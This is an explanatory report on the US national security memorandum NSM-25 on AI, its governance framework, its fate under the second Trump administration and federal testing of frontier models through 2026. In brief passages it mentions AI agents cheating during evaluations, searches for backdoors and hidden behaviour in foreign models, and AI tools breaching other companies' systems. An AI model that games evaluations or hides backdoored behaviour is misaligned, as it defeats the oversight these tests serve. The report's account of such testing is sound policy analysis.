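# What happened to NSM-25, the US national security memorandum on AI, under the second Trump administration

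## What did NSM-25 order, and what did it depend on?

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024, ordered the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments doing national security work to adopt artificial intelligence faster, put safeguards around its use, and help American developers stay ahead of foreign rivals. Less than three months later, on his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum. NSM-25 stayed in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

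### What kind of document it was

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Presidents have used such documents since the Second World War, often in secret, and each tends to rename the series. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) lists George W. Bush's National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directives and the National Security Presidential Memoranda of Trump's first term. The name makes no legal difference. In the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), Randolph Moss, then an acting assistant attorney general, advised the White House counsel that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order. Moss added that, unless its text says otherwise, a directive remains in effect after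 a new president takes office, until a president acts on it.

A later president can undo such a document just as easily, without a vote of Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can make a policy harder to reverse by writing it into law. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, a forecast for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) wrote that Trump could rescind all or part of NSM-25 through a new memorandum or executive order. Trump could also informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it before issuing any formal document. A memorandum can therefore remain in force while agencies do little to carry it out.

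NSM-25 bound federal agencies but not private companies. Its governance rules covered the intelligence agencies and any other agency that used AI in a national security system, but the Executive Office of the President was exempt. The law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) summarizes national security systems as information systems for intelligence, code-breaking, military command, weapons and classified work. Private developers appear throughout the text, but the testing that Biden asked of them was voluntary. The closing provisions of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made all of the work subject to available funds and gave nobody a right to enforce the memorandum in court. Companies and advocacy groups therefore could not sue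 over missed deadlines, and pressure to do the work had to come from the White House.

### What Biden told the agencies to do

Biden set three objectives in NSM-25: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards; and to keep building a stable international framework for governing AI with allies. Under these objectives, Shaw counted more than 80 mandatory tasks for agencies. The memorandum focused mostly on frontier AI models, which it defines as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance.

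NSM-25 declared that lawfully bringing highly skilled foreign AI workers into the country was a national security priority. Biden directed the State Department, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to use every available legal authority to attract them, and the national security adviser to look for ways to speed up visas. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had to consider the needs of large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities. The White House chief of staff was to coordinate faster permits for data centers, power lines and clean energy. In *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston read the verb "coordinate" as a tacit admission of weakness, since Congress and state and local governments hold much of the authority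 over budgets and regulation.

A second set of orders concerned espionage. Biden ordered a review of the government's intelligence priorities so that spy agencies would pay more attention to foreign threats against American AI developers and chip makers. The Director of National Intelligence had to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would give outsiders access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or other proprietary knowledge. The memorandum calls the most sensitive items "critical technical artifacts". These include, above all, a trained model's weights, the numerical values that encode what it has learned.

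Biden made the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Commerce Department, the government's main point of contact with private developers for safety testing. AISI was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, while the National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to build up classified testing of cyber and nuclear risks.

NSM-25 ordered the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to lead a working group on procurement. The group had to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules that would speed up contracts, keep safety checks in place and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. The memorandum also required the State Department to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI, including its military use, and the Pentagon to study which allies might develop and share AI systems with the United States.

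The reporting duties were meant to outlast any one administration. Seven departments and offices, including State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, each had to report to the president on their work within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. Biden did not order them to publish these reports, which limits what outsiders can learn about compliance.

### The AI Framework

The governance assignments were the most detailed. Biden required each covered agency to have a chief AI officer and a governance board, and told department heads to issue their own guidance on managing AI risk. The substantive rules were in a companion document released the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), or AI Framework. According to CSIS, one reason for keeping the documents separate was that the AI Framework would be easier to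 amend than the memorandum.

The AI Framework has nine prohibitions. For example, agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. Several of the prohibitions are narrow. Two forbid only what would be unlawful anyway, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. Another allows AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if the system has passed rigorous testing and trained staff oversee the estimates.

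High-impact AI is permitted under conditions. The category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, civil rights, privacy, safety or similar interests. The AI Framework presumes that certain uses qualify, including real-time biometric tracking of individuals for military or police action, and labeling someone a suspected terrorist where the label could affect that person's liberty or job. Before using such a system, an agency had to:

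- assess its purpose, expected benefits, risks and data, and refrain from using it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks;
- test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have reviewers outside the development team evaluate it;
- look for unlawful discrimination, train the operators, and make particular people accountable for decisions that relied on the system.

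Agencies had to keep monitoring AI systems after deployment. A chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, for example where compliance would seriously impede critical operations, but had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the AI Framework deferred to the Pentagon's existing policy, Directive 3000.09.

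Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that the safeguards would speed AI adoption. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said in the speech announcing the memorandum, which CSIS quotes. Allen and Goldston found the argument plausible, adding that officials who fear breaking a rule they don't know about tend to avoid new tools, and that a clear list of bans and approval procedures reduces that fear.

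### The documents it leaned on

NSM-25 was written to fulfil section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), Biden's broad AI order of October 2023, which gave senior aides 270 days to submit a proposed memorandum on AI in national security systems and in military and intelligence work. The deadline for the proposal was 26 July 2024, and Biden signed the memorandum about three months later. Signing it completed the task, so NSM-25 no longer needed section 4.8 when the order was later revoked. Its definitions were more vulnerable to the revocation, because NSM-25 adopts them from section 3 of the order. Several of its assignments, including AISI's guidance for developers, also build on work that the order had started.

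NSM-25's other main tie was to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for AI in civilian agencies. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, required minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, but excluded national security systems. In its response to public comments on the draft policy, OMB (2024) noted that commenters objected to this exclusion because they worried agencies could exempt law enforcement or immigration tools by citing a trivial national security purpose. The AI Framework supplied rules for the excluded systems. Biden called it the counterpart of M-24-10 "and any successor OMB policies", and wanted the two sets of rules to be as consistent as possible.

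That wording only partly allowed for change on the civilian side. The AI Framework also takes some of its presumed high-impact uses directly from an appendix to M-24-10, without mentioning successors. Shaw noted before the inauguration that Trump could effectively keep M-24-10's "rights-impacting" uses out of the AI Framework by repealing or revising that memo, without changing NSM-25.

The third link was to NSM-2, Biden's 2021 memorandum on how the National Security Council worked, under which the council's deputies committee was to approve and update the AI Framework. Trump revoked NSM-2 on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). But NSM-25 had allowed for "any successor process", and Trump kept a deputies committee, so there was still a way to amend the AI Framework.

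### A calendar that ran into the next presidency

Biden had 88 days left in office when he signed NSM-25. The public text contains 30 tasks with deadlines counted from that date.

| Deadline | Date | Tasks | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23 November 2024 | 1 | Working group on AI procurement |
| 45 days | 8 December 2024 | 1 | Coordination group of chief AI officers |
| 90 days | 22 January 2025 | 3 | Review of intelligence priorities; talks on visa processing; talent committee |
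| 120 days | 21 February 2025 | 4 | Classified cyber testing; nuclear-risk testing; strategy on international norms |
| 150 days | 23 March 2025 | 2 | Cybersecurity guidance; study of joint development with allies |
| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | 10 | Tests of two frontier models; departments' AI governance guidance; supply-chain list |
| 210 days | 22 May 2025 | 2 | Procurement recommendations; plan for classified chemical and biological tests |
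| 240 days | 21 June 2025 | 1 | Support for AI tools that improve biosafety |
| 270 days | 21 July 2025 | 4 | First departmental reports to the president; first AISI report on its findings |
| 365 days | 24 October 2025 | 1 | Joint report of the coordination group |
| 540 days | 17 April 2026 | 1 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Only two of NSM-25's 30 dated tasks fell due before Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, and both were to set up a committee. Biden's staff may have finished some later tasks early; Shaw expected them to complete the recommendations on intelligence priorities before they left. The AI Framework, which had its own timetable, required agencies without a chief AI officer to appoint one by 23 December 2024, but its safeguards for high-impact AI did not take effect until 22 April 2025.

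### What analysts expected

Before the election, Allen and Goldston pointed out that a new president would be in office for many of the deadlines, whoever won. They thought Trump might cancel particular provisions and keep the rest. After the vote, Covington left open whether Trump would rescind, replace or maintain the memorandum. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trump was expected to reverse Biden's AI agenda, which it counted as including the new national security guidance, in favor of freedom for the technology.

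Other forecasters separated NSM-25 from EO 14110, which Trump had promised to cancel. The Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (2024) predicted that Trump would cancel the order but probably support the memorandum's broad goals, because his own 2019 order on AI had also sought American leadership and stronger national security. Carnegie also considered AISI's position secure because it had support in both parties. In *Most AI National Security Regs Likely To Remain in Place*, Skadden lawyers Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2024) also expected little softening of these rules, but their evidence came mainly from export controls and investment rules aimed at China. They mentioned NSM-25 only briefly, as a modest step toward faster innovation. Soliman (2024), in *To counter China, Trump's administration should build on Biden AI memo*, recommended continuity because both presidents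 treated China as the main rival in AI.

Shaw assessed each provision's chances of survival. He thought the passages on bias and discrimination would probably be removed first, and they were easy to cut. Measures against foreign espionage seemed safe and might be expanded, perhaps naming China openly, which Biden had avoided. Faster permits for data centers would probably survive without the emphasis on clean power. The fate of the skilled immigration provisions was hard to predict because Trump's advisers disagreed about the issue. The testing and risk-management provisions had a fair chance because they imposed no duties on companies, but their survival depended on whether the new team saw safeguards as Sullivan did or as an obstacle to innovation. Shaw also warned that even if the administration agreed with much of the memorandum, it could find it more convenient to repeal the whole text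 and write replacements where needed.

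## Why did NSM-25 stay in force until June 2026, and was it carried out?

Within three days of returning to office, Trump had ordered three reviews that covered NSM-25. But he left the memorandum in force for another sixteen months, while his staff rewrote the parallel civilian rules and the Pentagon adopted its own strategy.

### The reviews of January 2025

Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions, but not NSM-25. One of the 78 was Biden's decision six days earlier to revoke National Security Presidential Memorandum 5, a directive on Cuba from Trump's first term.

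Trump ordered his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued between 20 January 2021 and 20 January 2025 for "harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values". The adviser had 45 days, until 6 March, to recommend which ones Trump should rescind. In the same order, Trump told the directors of his domestic and economic policy councils to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders. NSM-25 fell within the adviser's review because of its date, and within the councils' review because Biden had issued it to fulfil a section of EO 14110.

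The third review came on 23 January in Executive Order 14179 (EO 14179), the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under EO 14110 and identify any that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". NSM-25 was a product of EO 14110, so this review clearly covered it too.

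EO 14179 told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind "agency actions" where the reviewers found a problem. But an agency head can withdraw only the agency's own guidance, not an instruction from the president, so ending NSM-25 still required Trump's signature. EO 14179 also told agencies to grant every available exemption while they worked on permanent changes. The obvious candidates in the AI Framework were the waivers that chief AI officers could grant for individual safeguards, for up to a year. Agencies may therefore have had a lawful way to relax the rules without any change to NSM-25.

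Neither order required the reviewers to publish their conclusions. NSM-25 remained in force after the 6 March deadline passed. Legally, this was because a directive by default outlasts the president who signed it, as the Justice Department described in 2000.

Trump's reason for leaving NSM-25 in force is harder to establish. His advisers may have agreed with much of it, as the Carnegie Endowment had predicted, or they may simply have had more urgent work. The wording of EO 14179 is some evidence that NSM-25 was a low priority. In the order, Trump named two OMB memos and gave the agency 60 days to revise them, but he did not name NSM-25 or set a deadline for the review that covered it.

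### New rules for civilian agencies

OMB issued both replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days late. M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced M-24-10, which covered the use of AI. M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), replaced OMB's *M-24-18* (2024), which covered purchasing.

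Much of the administrative structure Biden set up survived. Under M-25-21, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), every agency must still have a chief AI officer, and larger agencies must also have a governance board chaired at deputy-secretary level. Agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list, although the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

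The safeguards for high-impact AI also remained substantial. An agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep people accountable for the results and, where appropriate, let those affected appeal to a human. The agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these standards. A chief AI officer may waive a requirement after a written risk assessment, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allows.

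OMB did loosen the rules in several places:

- M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the new policy has a single high-impact category and avoids "new layers of approvals".
- OMB dropped the general duties to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let people opt out in favor of a human. It also dropped a specific duty to assess effects on equity, though impact assessments must still address unlawful discrimination.
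- Small, short pilot projects can go ahead without the full safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them.
- Agencies received a new deadline of 3 April 2026 to document their safeguards. The deadline in M-24-10 had been 1 December 2024.

The purchasing memo changed less. OMB kept the requirement that officials from different specialties work together on AI contracts. Agencies must also permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on nonpublic government data without explicit consent. OMB strengthened the preference for American products.

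FAS, a science policy organization in Washington, found that M-25-21 had similar elements to Biden's guidance but was more flexible and depended more on each agency's choices. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* reported that an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the core governance requirements had survived but was unsure how well agencies would carry them out.

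### What the new rules meant for the AI Framework

None of this applied directly to national security systems. The law firm Crowell had noted in *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government’s Use of AI* and *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* that Biden's two memos excluded them, and OMB kept the exclusion in both replacements. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact safeguards in M-25-21 and from all of M-25-22, even for systems outside the national security category, so the AI Framework mattered more for them than any OMB memo.

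An agency official who read M-25-21 might not have learned that the AI Framework existed. While preparing M-24-10, OMB had defended excluding national security systems by pointing to the memorandum that became NSM-25. A footnote to M-25-21 again explained that "other policy" governs these systems, but gave three different examples: the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, the intelligence community's ethics principles, and Directive 3000.09. Since these were only examples, leaving out NSM-25 did not weaken it legally, but the omission suggests that OMB had little interest in reminding agencies of the memorandum.

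Biden had allowed for successors to M-24-10, so M-25-21 became the AI Framework's civilian counterpart on 3 April. The Framework's own safeguards for high-impact AI were due to take effect on 22 April. The two sets of rules were meant to be consistent, but changing the Framework still required someone to propose amendments and the National Security Council's deputies committee to approve them.

It was unclear whether the uses that the AI Framework borrowed from the appendix to M-24-10 still applied after OMB rescinded that memo. A lawyer could argue that they did, because the AI Framework had adopted the list as it stood in October 2024, or that they lost their force when the memo was rescinded. M-25-21 has its own list of presumed high-impact uses, but OMB did not explain how that list related to the AI Framework.

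The civilian rules had moved closer to the AI Framework in one respect, which reduced the mismatch in practice. Biden's staff had already used a single "high-impact" category for national security, and OMB adopted the same term six months later. Both sets of rules cover AI whose output is a principal basis for serious decisions, and both call for testing, independent review, monitoring and controlled waivers. The deadlines differed more, since on paper national security agencies had to apply their safeguards from 22 April 2025, almost a year before civilian agencies had to document theirs.

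### The AI Action Plan

EO 14179 also called for an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the plan contains recommended policy actions. NSM-25, by contrast, gave agencies mandatory tasks.

The plan recommended that the Pentagon identify the AI skills its workforce needed, choose priority work to automate, build a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Separately, it called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers and wider use of classified computing. On biosecurity, it recommended that federally funded research institutions get synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers.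 It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious buyers.

Several of these measures addressed the same subjects as NSM-25, which had ordered work on AI talent, government computing facilities suited to large-scale AI, and AI tools for biosafety. The methods sometimes differed. On biosecurity, for example, Biden had asked agencies to support new screening tools, while Trump's plan relied on conditions attached to research funding. NSM-25 had no close equivalent to the proving ground or the emergency computing agreements.

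This overlap makes it hard to attribute later work to NSM-25, because an agency could do what Biden had ordered and cite Trump's plan as the reason. The Pentagon cited Trump's plan when it reorganized its AI office in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes a memo of 14 August in which Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, had the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Feinberg wrote that the move implemented the action plan's directive to increase AI adoption.

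### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a much more aggressive approach in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy. He wanted an "AI-first" force, with seven leading projects that included a competitive program to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and the development of AI agents to support battle management. The newest commercial models were to reach military users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth cited EO 14179 and the AI Action Plan as authority. He did not mention NSM-25 in the public text, although the memorandum was still in force.

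Hegseth treated much of the Pentagon's internal review process as an obstacle. His list of "blockers" included testing and certification, security approvals for software, contracting and limits on data sharing. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". In the strategy, he told officials to see moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

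That waiver power was hard to reconcile with the AI Framework. Read literally, it covered the framework's testing and review requirements, none of which came from a statute. But those requirements rested on a presidential memorandum, which a cabinet secretary has no authority to override. The framework also allowed only chief AI officers to waive them and required that waivers be reported promptly to the national security adviser. Hegseth did not address the conflict, but directed the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his strategy.

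Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term since 2021 for its approach to trustworthy AI. He told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose developers restricted lawful military uses. He also gave it 180 days to add standard language permitting "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. The AI company Anthropic objected to giving up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

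Others questioned the assumption that safeguards slow the military down. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because operators learn from good testing what a system can and cannot do (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Pentagon had made a similar case in its 2022 plan, saying that responsible AI would overcome hesitancy and speed adoption, and Jake Sullivan later argued the same for NSM-25. Hegseth's approach makes sense if paperwork is the main cause of delay, but cutting tests could slow adoption if soldiers hold back because they distrust the tools.

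### Did agencies do the work?

Outside the testing of frontier models, the clearest example of a completed task is the AI Framework, which Section 4.2 of NSM-25 called for and the White House released on the day Biden signed the memorandum. The Pentagon also had a senior official in charge of AI, as NSM-25 required, but it had created that office in 2022, so the office does not show that the memorandum changed anything.

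The AI Framework required agencies to list their high-impact AI every year, but the evidence on these inventories is also ambiguous. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's October 2026 report on the military's responsible use of AI. That figure covers AI uses of every kind, and it doesn't show how many were high-impact or whether the AI Framework prompted anyone to count them.

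GAO's report also contains the most detailed public evidence on how the Pentagon managed AI risk in this period. GAO examined the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, which has 64 lines of effort. Oliverio reported that 29 of these were unfinished in April 2026 and that the division responsible for the work had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February. A council meant to coordinate responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

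These figures measure progress on the Pentagon's own plan, which predates NSM-25 by two years. They don't measure whether the Pentagon carried out the memorandum, but they are relevant to its capacity to do so. The council's long break included April 2025, when the Pentagon's guidance on AI governance under NSM-25 was due and the safeguards for high-impact AI took effect. A division with seven vacancies would probably have struggled to help the rest of the department apply a second set of rules, particularly after Hegseth told officials to remove such rules.

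In its September 2025 government-wide review, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements in five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. NSM-25 was not among these sources, but GAO included only requirements that applied government-wide, so the omission does not mean that GAO considered the memorandum defunct. Officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet with the auditors.

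For most of NSM-25's other dated tasks, it is unclear whether agencies completed the work. These tasks include the procurement working group and its recommendations, the coordination group of chief AI officers, the departments' guidance on AI governance, and the State Department's strategy on international norms. Agencies may have continued this work, since Trump cancelled none of the tasks in EO 14148 or EO 14179, some of the work was classified, and agencies could have finished parts of it without an announcement. But the fact that the memorandum stayed in force is weak evidence that they did the work, because nobody outside the government could enforce the deadlines.

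The departments' reports to the president would have answered many of these questions. The first were due in July 2025, but the departments did not have to publish them. The second would have been due in July 2026, about six weeks after Trump replaced the memorandum.

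## What became of the testing of frontier models that NSM-25 ordered?

The government kept testing frontier models after AISI became CAISI and after Trump replaced NSM-25. CAISI signed agreements with more developers, but it had fewer risks to examine and a new duty to compare American models with foreign ones. In June 2026 Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to decide which models the government should review for hacking abilities.

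### Who was to test what

NSM-25 divided the testing by type of risk and level of secrecy. AISI, a unit of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), led the unclassified tests. These covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems' ability to act autonomously. Where appropriate, they also covered risks to civil rights, such as discrimination. The Energy Department led all testing for nuclear risks.

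| Lead | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Build the capacity for rapid classified tests of offensive cyber abilities | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy | Seek to build the capacity to test for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 |
| AISI | Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
| AISI | Issue guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | 22 April 2025 |
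| AISI | Develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and reasoning | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy | Complete first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security, AISI | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Energy | Set up a pilot project for those tests | 21 July 2025 |

AISI's first tests had to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. AISI was to share the results with the national security adviser and the developer, but it had no power to delay a release.

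The Energy Department had to complete its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training that might bring out more dangerous abilities). For chemical and biological threats, the first steps were only a plan and a pilot project. The planners had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for work on offensive weapons.

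AISI started with coordination, announcing a taskforce on 20 November 2024 called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its founding members included the NSA, ten of the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, described this as work "directed by" the memorandum, which makes the taskforce one of the clearest products of NSM-25. The taskforce outlasted AISI, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies.

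### How AISI became CAISI

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the change on 3 June 2025 in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which limits he meant, since AISI's tests were voluntary.

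Much of CAISI's role matched NSM-25. It would stay within NIST and remain the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations, and work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The list of risks still included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

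Lutnick left out autonomy, discrimination and freedom of expression. He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which could discourage research into dangers that no model has yet shown. But he gave the three subjects he kept only as examples, so CAISI could still study autonomy.

CAISI also received functions that NSM-25 had not given AISI. It was to assess the abilities of foreign AI systems, look for backdoors and other hidden behavior in them, and track international competition in AI. It would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

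According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models, which was also AISI's main task under NSM-25. The plan also called for CAISI to help make AI part of the standards and practices of teams that respond to cyberattacks. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations for recognizing that the most powerful systems may soon pose new kinds of risk.

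### Agreements and evaluations

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of participating developers to at least five. AISI had already made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as ongoing under updated terms.

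By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These included tests of advanced models that were still unreleased, so CAISI very probably exceeded Biden's minimum of two, although NIST did not list the models and the agreements also cover tests after release. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse to do it.

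The detailed evaluations that CAISI published were of Chinese models. It examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated Kimi the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though still behind the leading American ones.

A later study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, shows how CAISI makes such comparisons. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's new model and three American ones on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had chosen the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the results. Two were not public, which made it less likely that their questions were in a model's training data.

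| Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Moving software between programming languages (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI used a method from educational testing to combine the scores. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results, giving the five subjects equal weight. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high as DeepSeek's.

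CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models released about two months earlier. The two assessments differed mainly because they used different tests. The model did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but worse on several others. CAISI also found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a similarly capable American model, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

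The study's subjects closely match those of the benchmarks that Biden had asked AISI to develop or recommend, and CAISI built two of the study's nine benchmarks itself. But NIST did not present the study as work under NSM-25, and the study measured general ability more than danger. Only the hacking challenges directly tested a skill that worried Biden, and no benchmark measured whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

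Less has come of the guidance that Biden ordered, which was to cover the use of AI for harassment and impersonation as well as weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page that uses CAISI's latest name, still lists guidelines and best practices among its functions, but only for security. The page also features a research post on AI agents that cheat during evaluations. The post is useful to test designers but much narrower than the guidance Biden ordered.

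### The classified tests

The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments and let specialists from other agencies take part. CAISI also had regular contact with the NSA and the nuclear laboratories through TRAINS. The government therefore had a way to carry out the classified tests in NSM-25, but that does not show whether the NSA and the Energy Department met their deadlines. Biden had asked for the nuclear findings to go to the president and the chemical and biological roadmap to go to the national security adviser, but he did not require either to be published.

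In an order of 2 June 2026, Trump told the NSA and two other agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Biden had given the NSA a similar task with a deadline of February 2025. The new order may mean that the NSA had not finished that task, or that Trump wanted a broader process that could also set an official threshold for review.

### The executive order of June 2026

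Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), three days before he replaced NSM-25. He gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a framework for reviewing the most capable models. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but CAISI does not appear in the order.

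The review would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified threshold for cyber abilities.
2. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

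All of this is voluntary, and Trump specified that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order calls for "the Federal Government" to have access but does not name an agency to receive it. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department already ran a voluntary program to test models before release. EO 14409 did not explain how its own arrangement would work with that program.

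Biden's tests were also voluntary, but they covered several kinds of risk, while Trump's framework focuses on cyber abilities. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* emphasized that such a review could let developers fix flaws before a model's public release.

An official told Semafor that the White House had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

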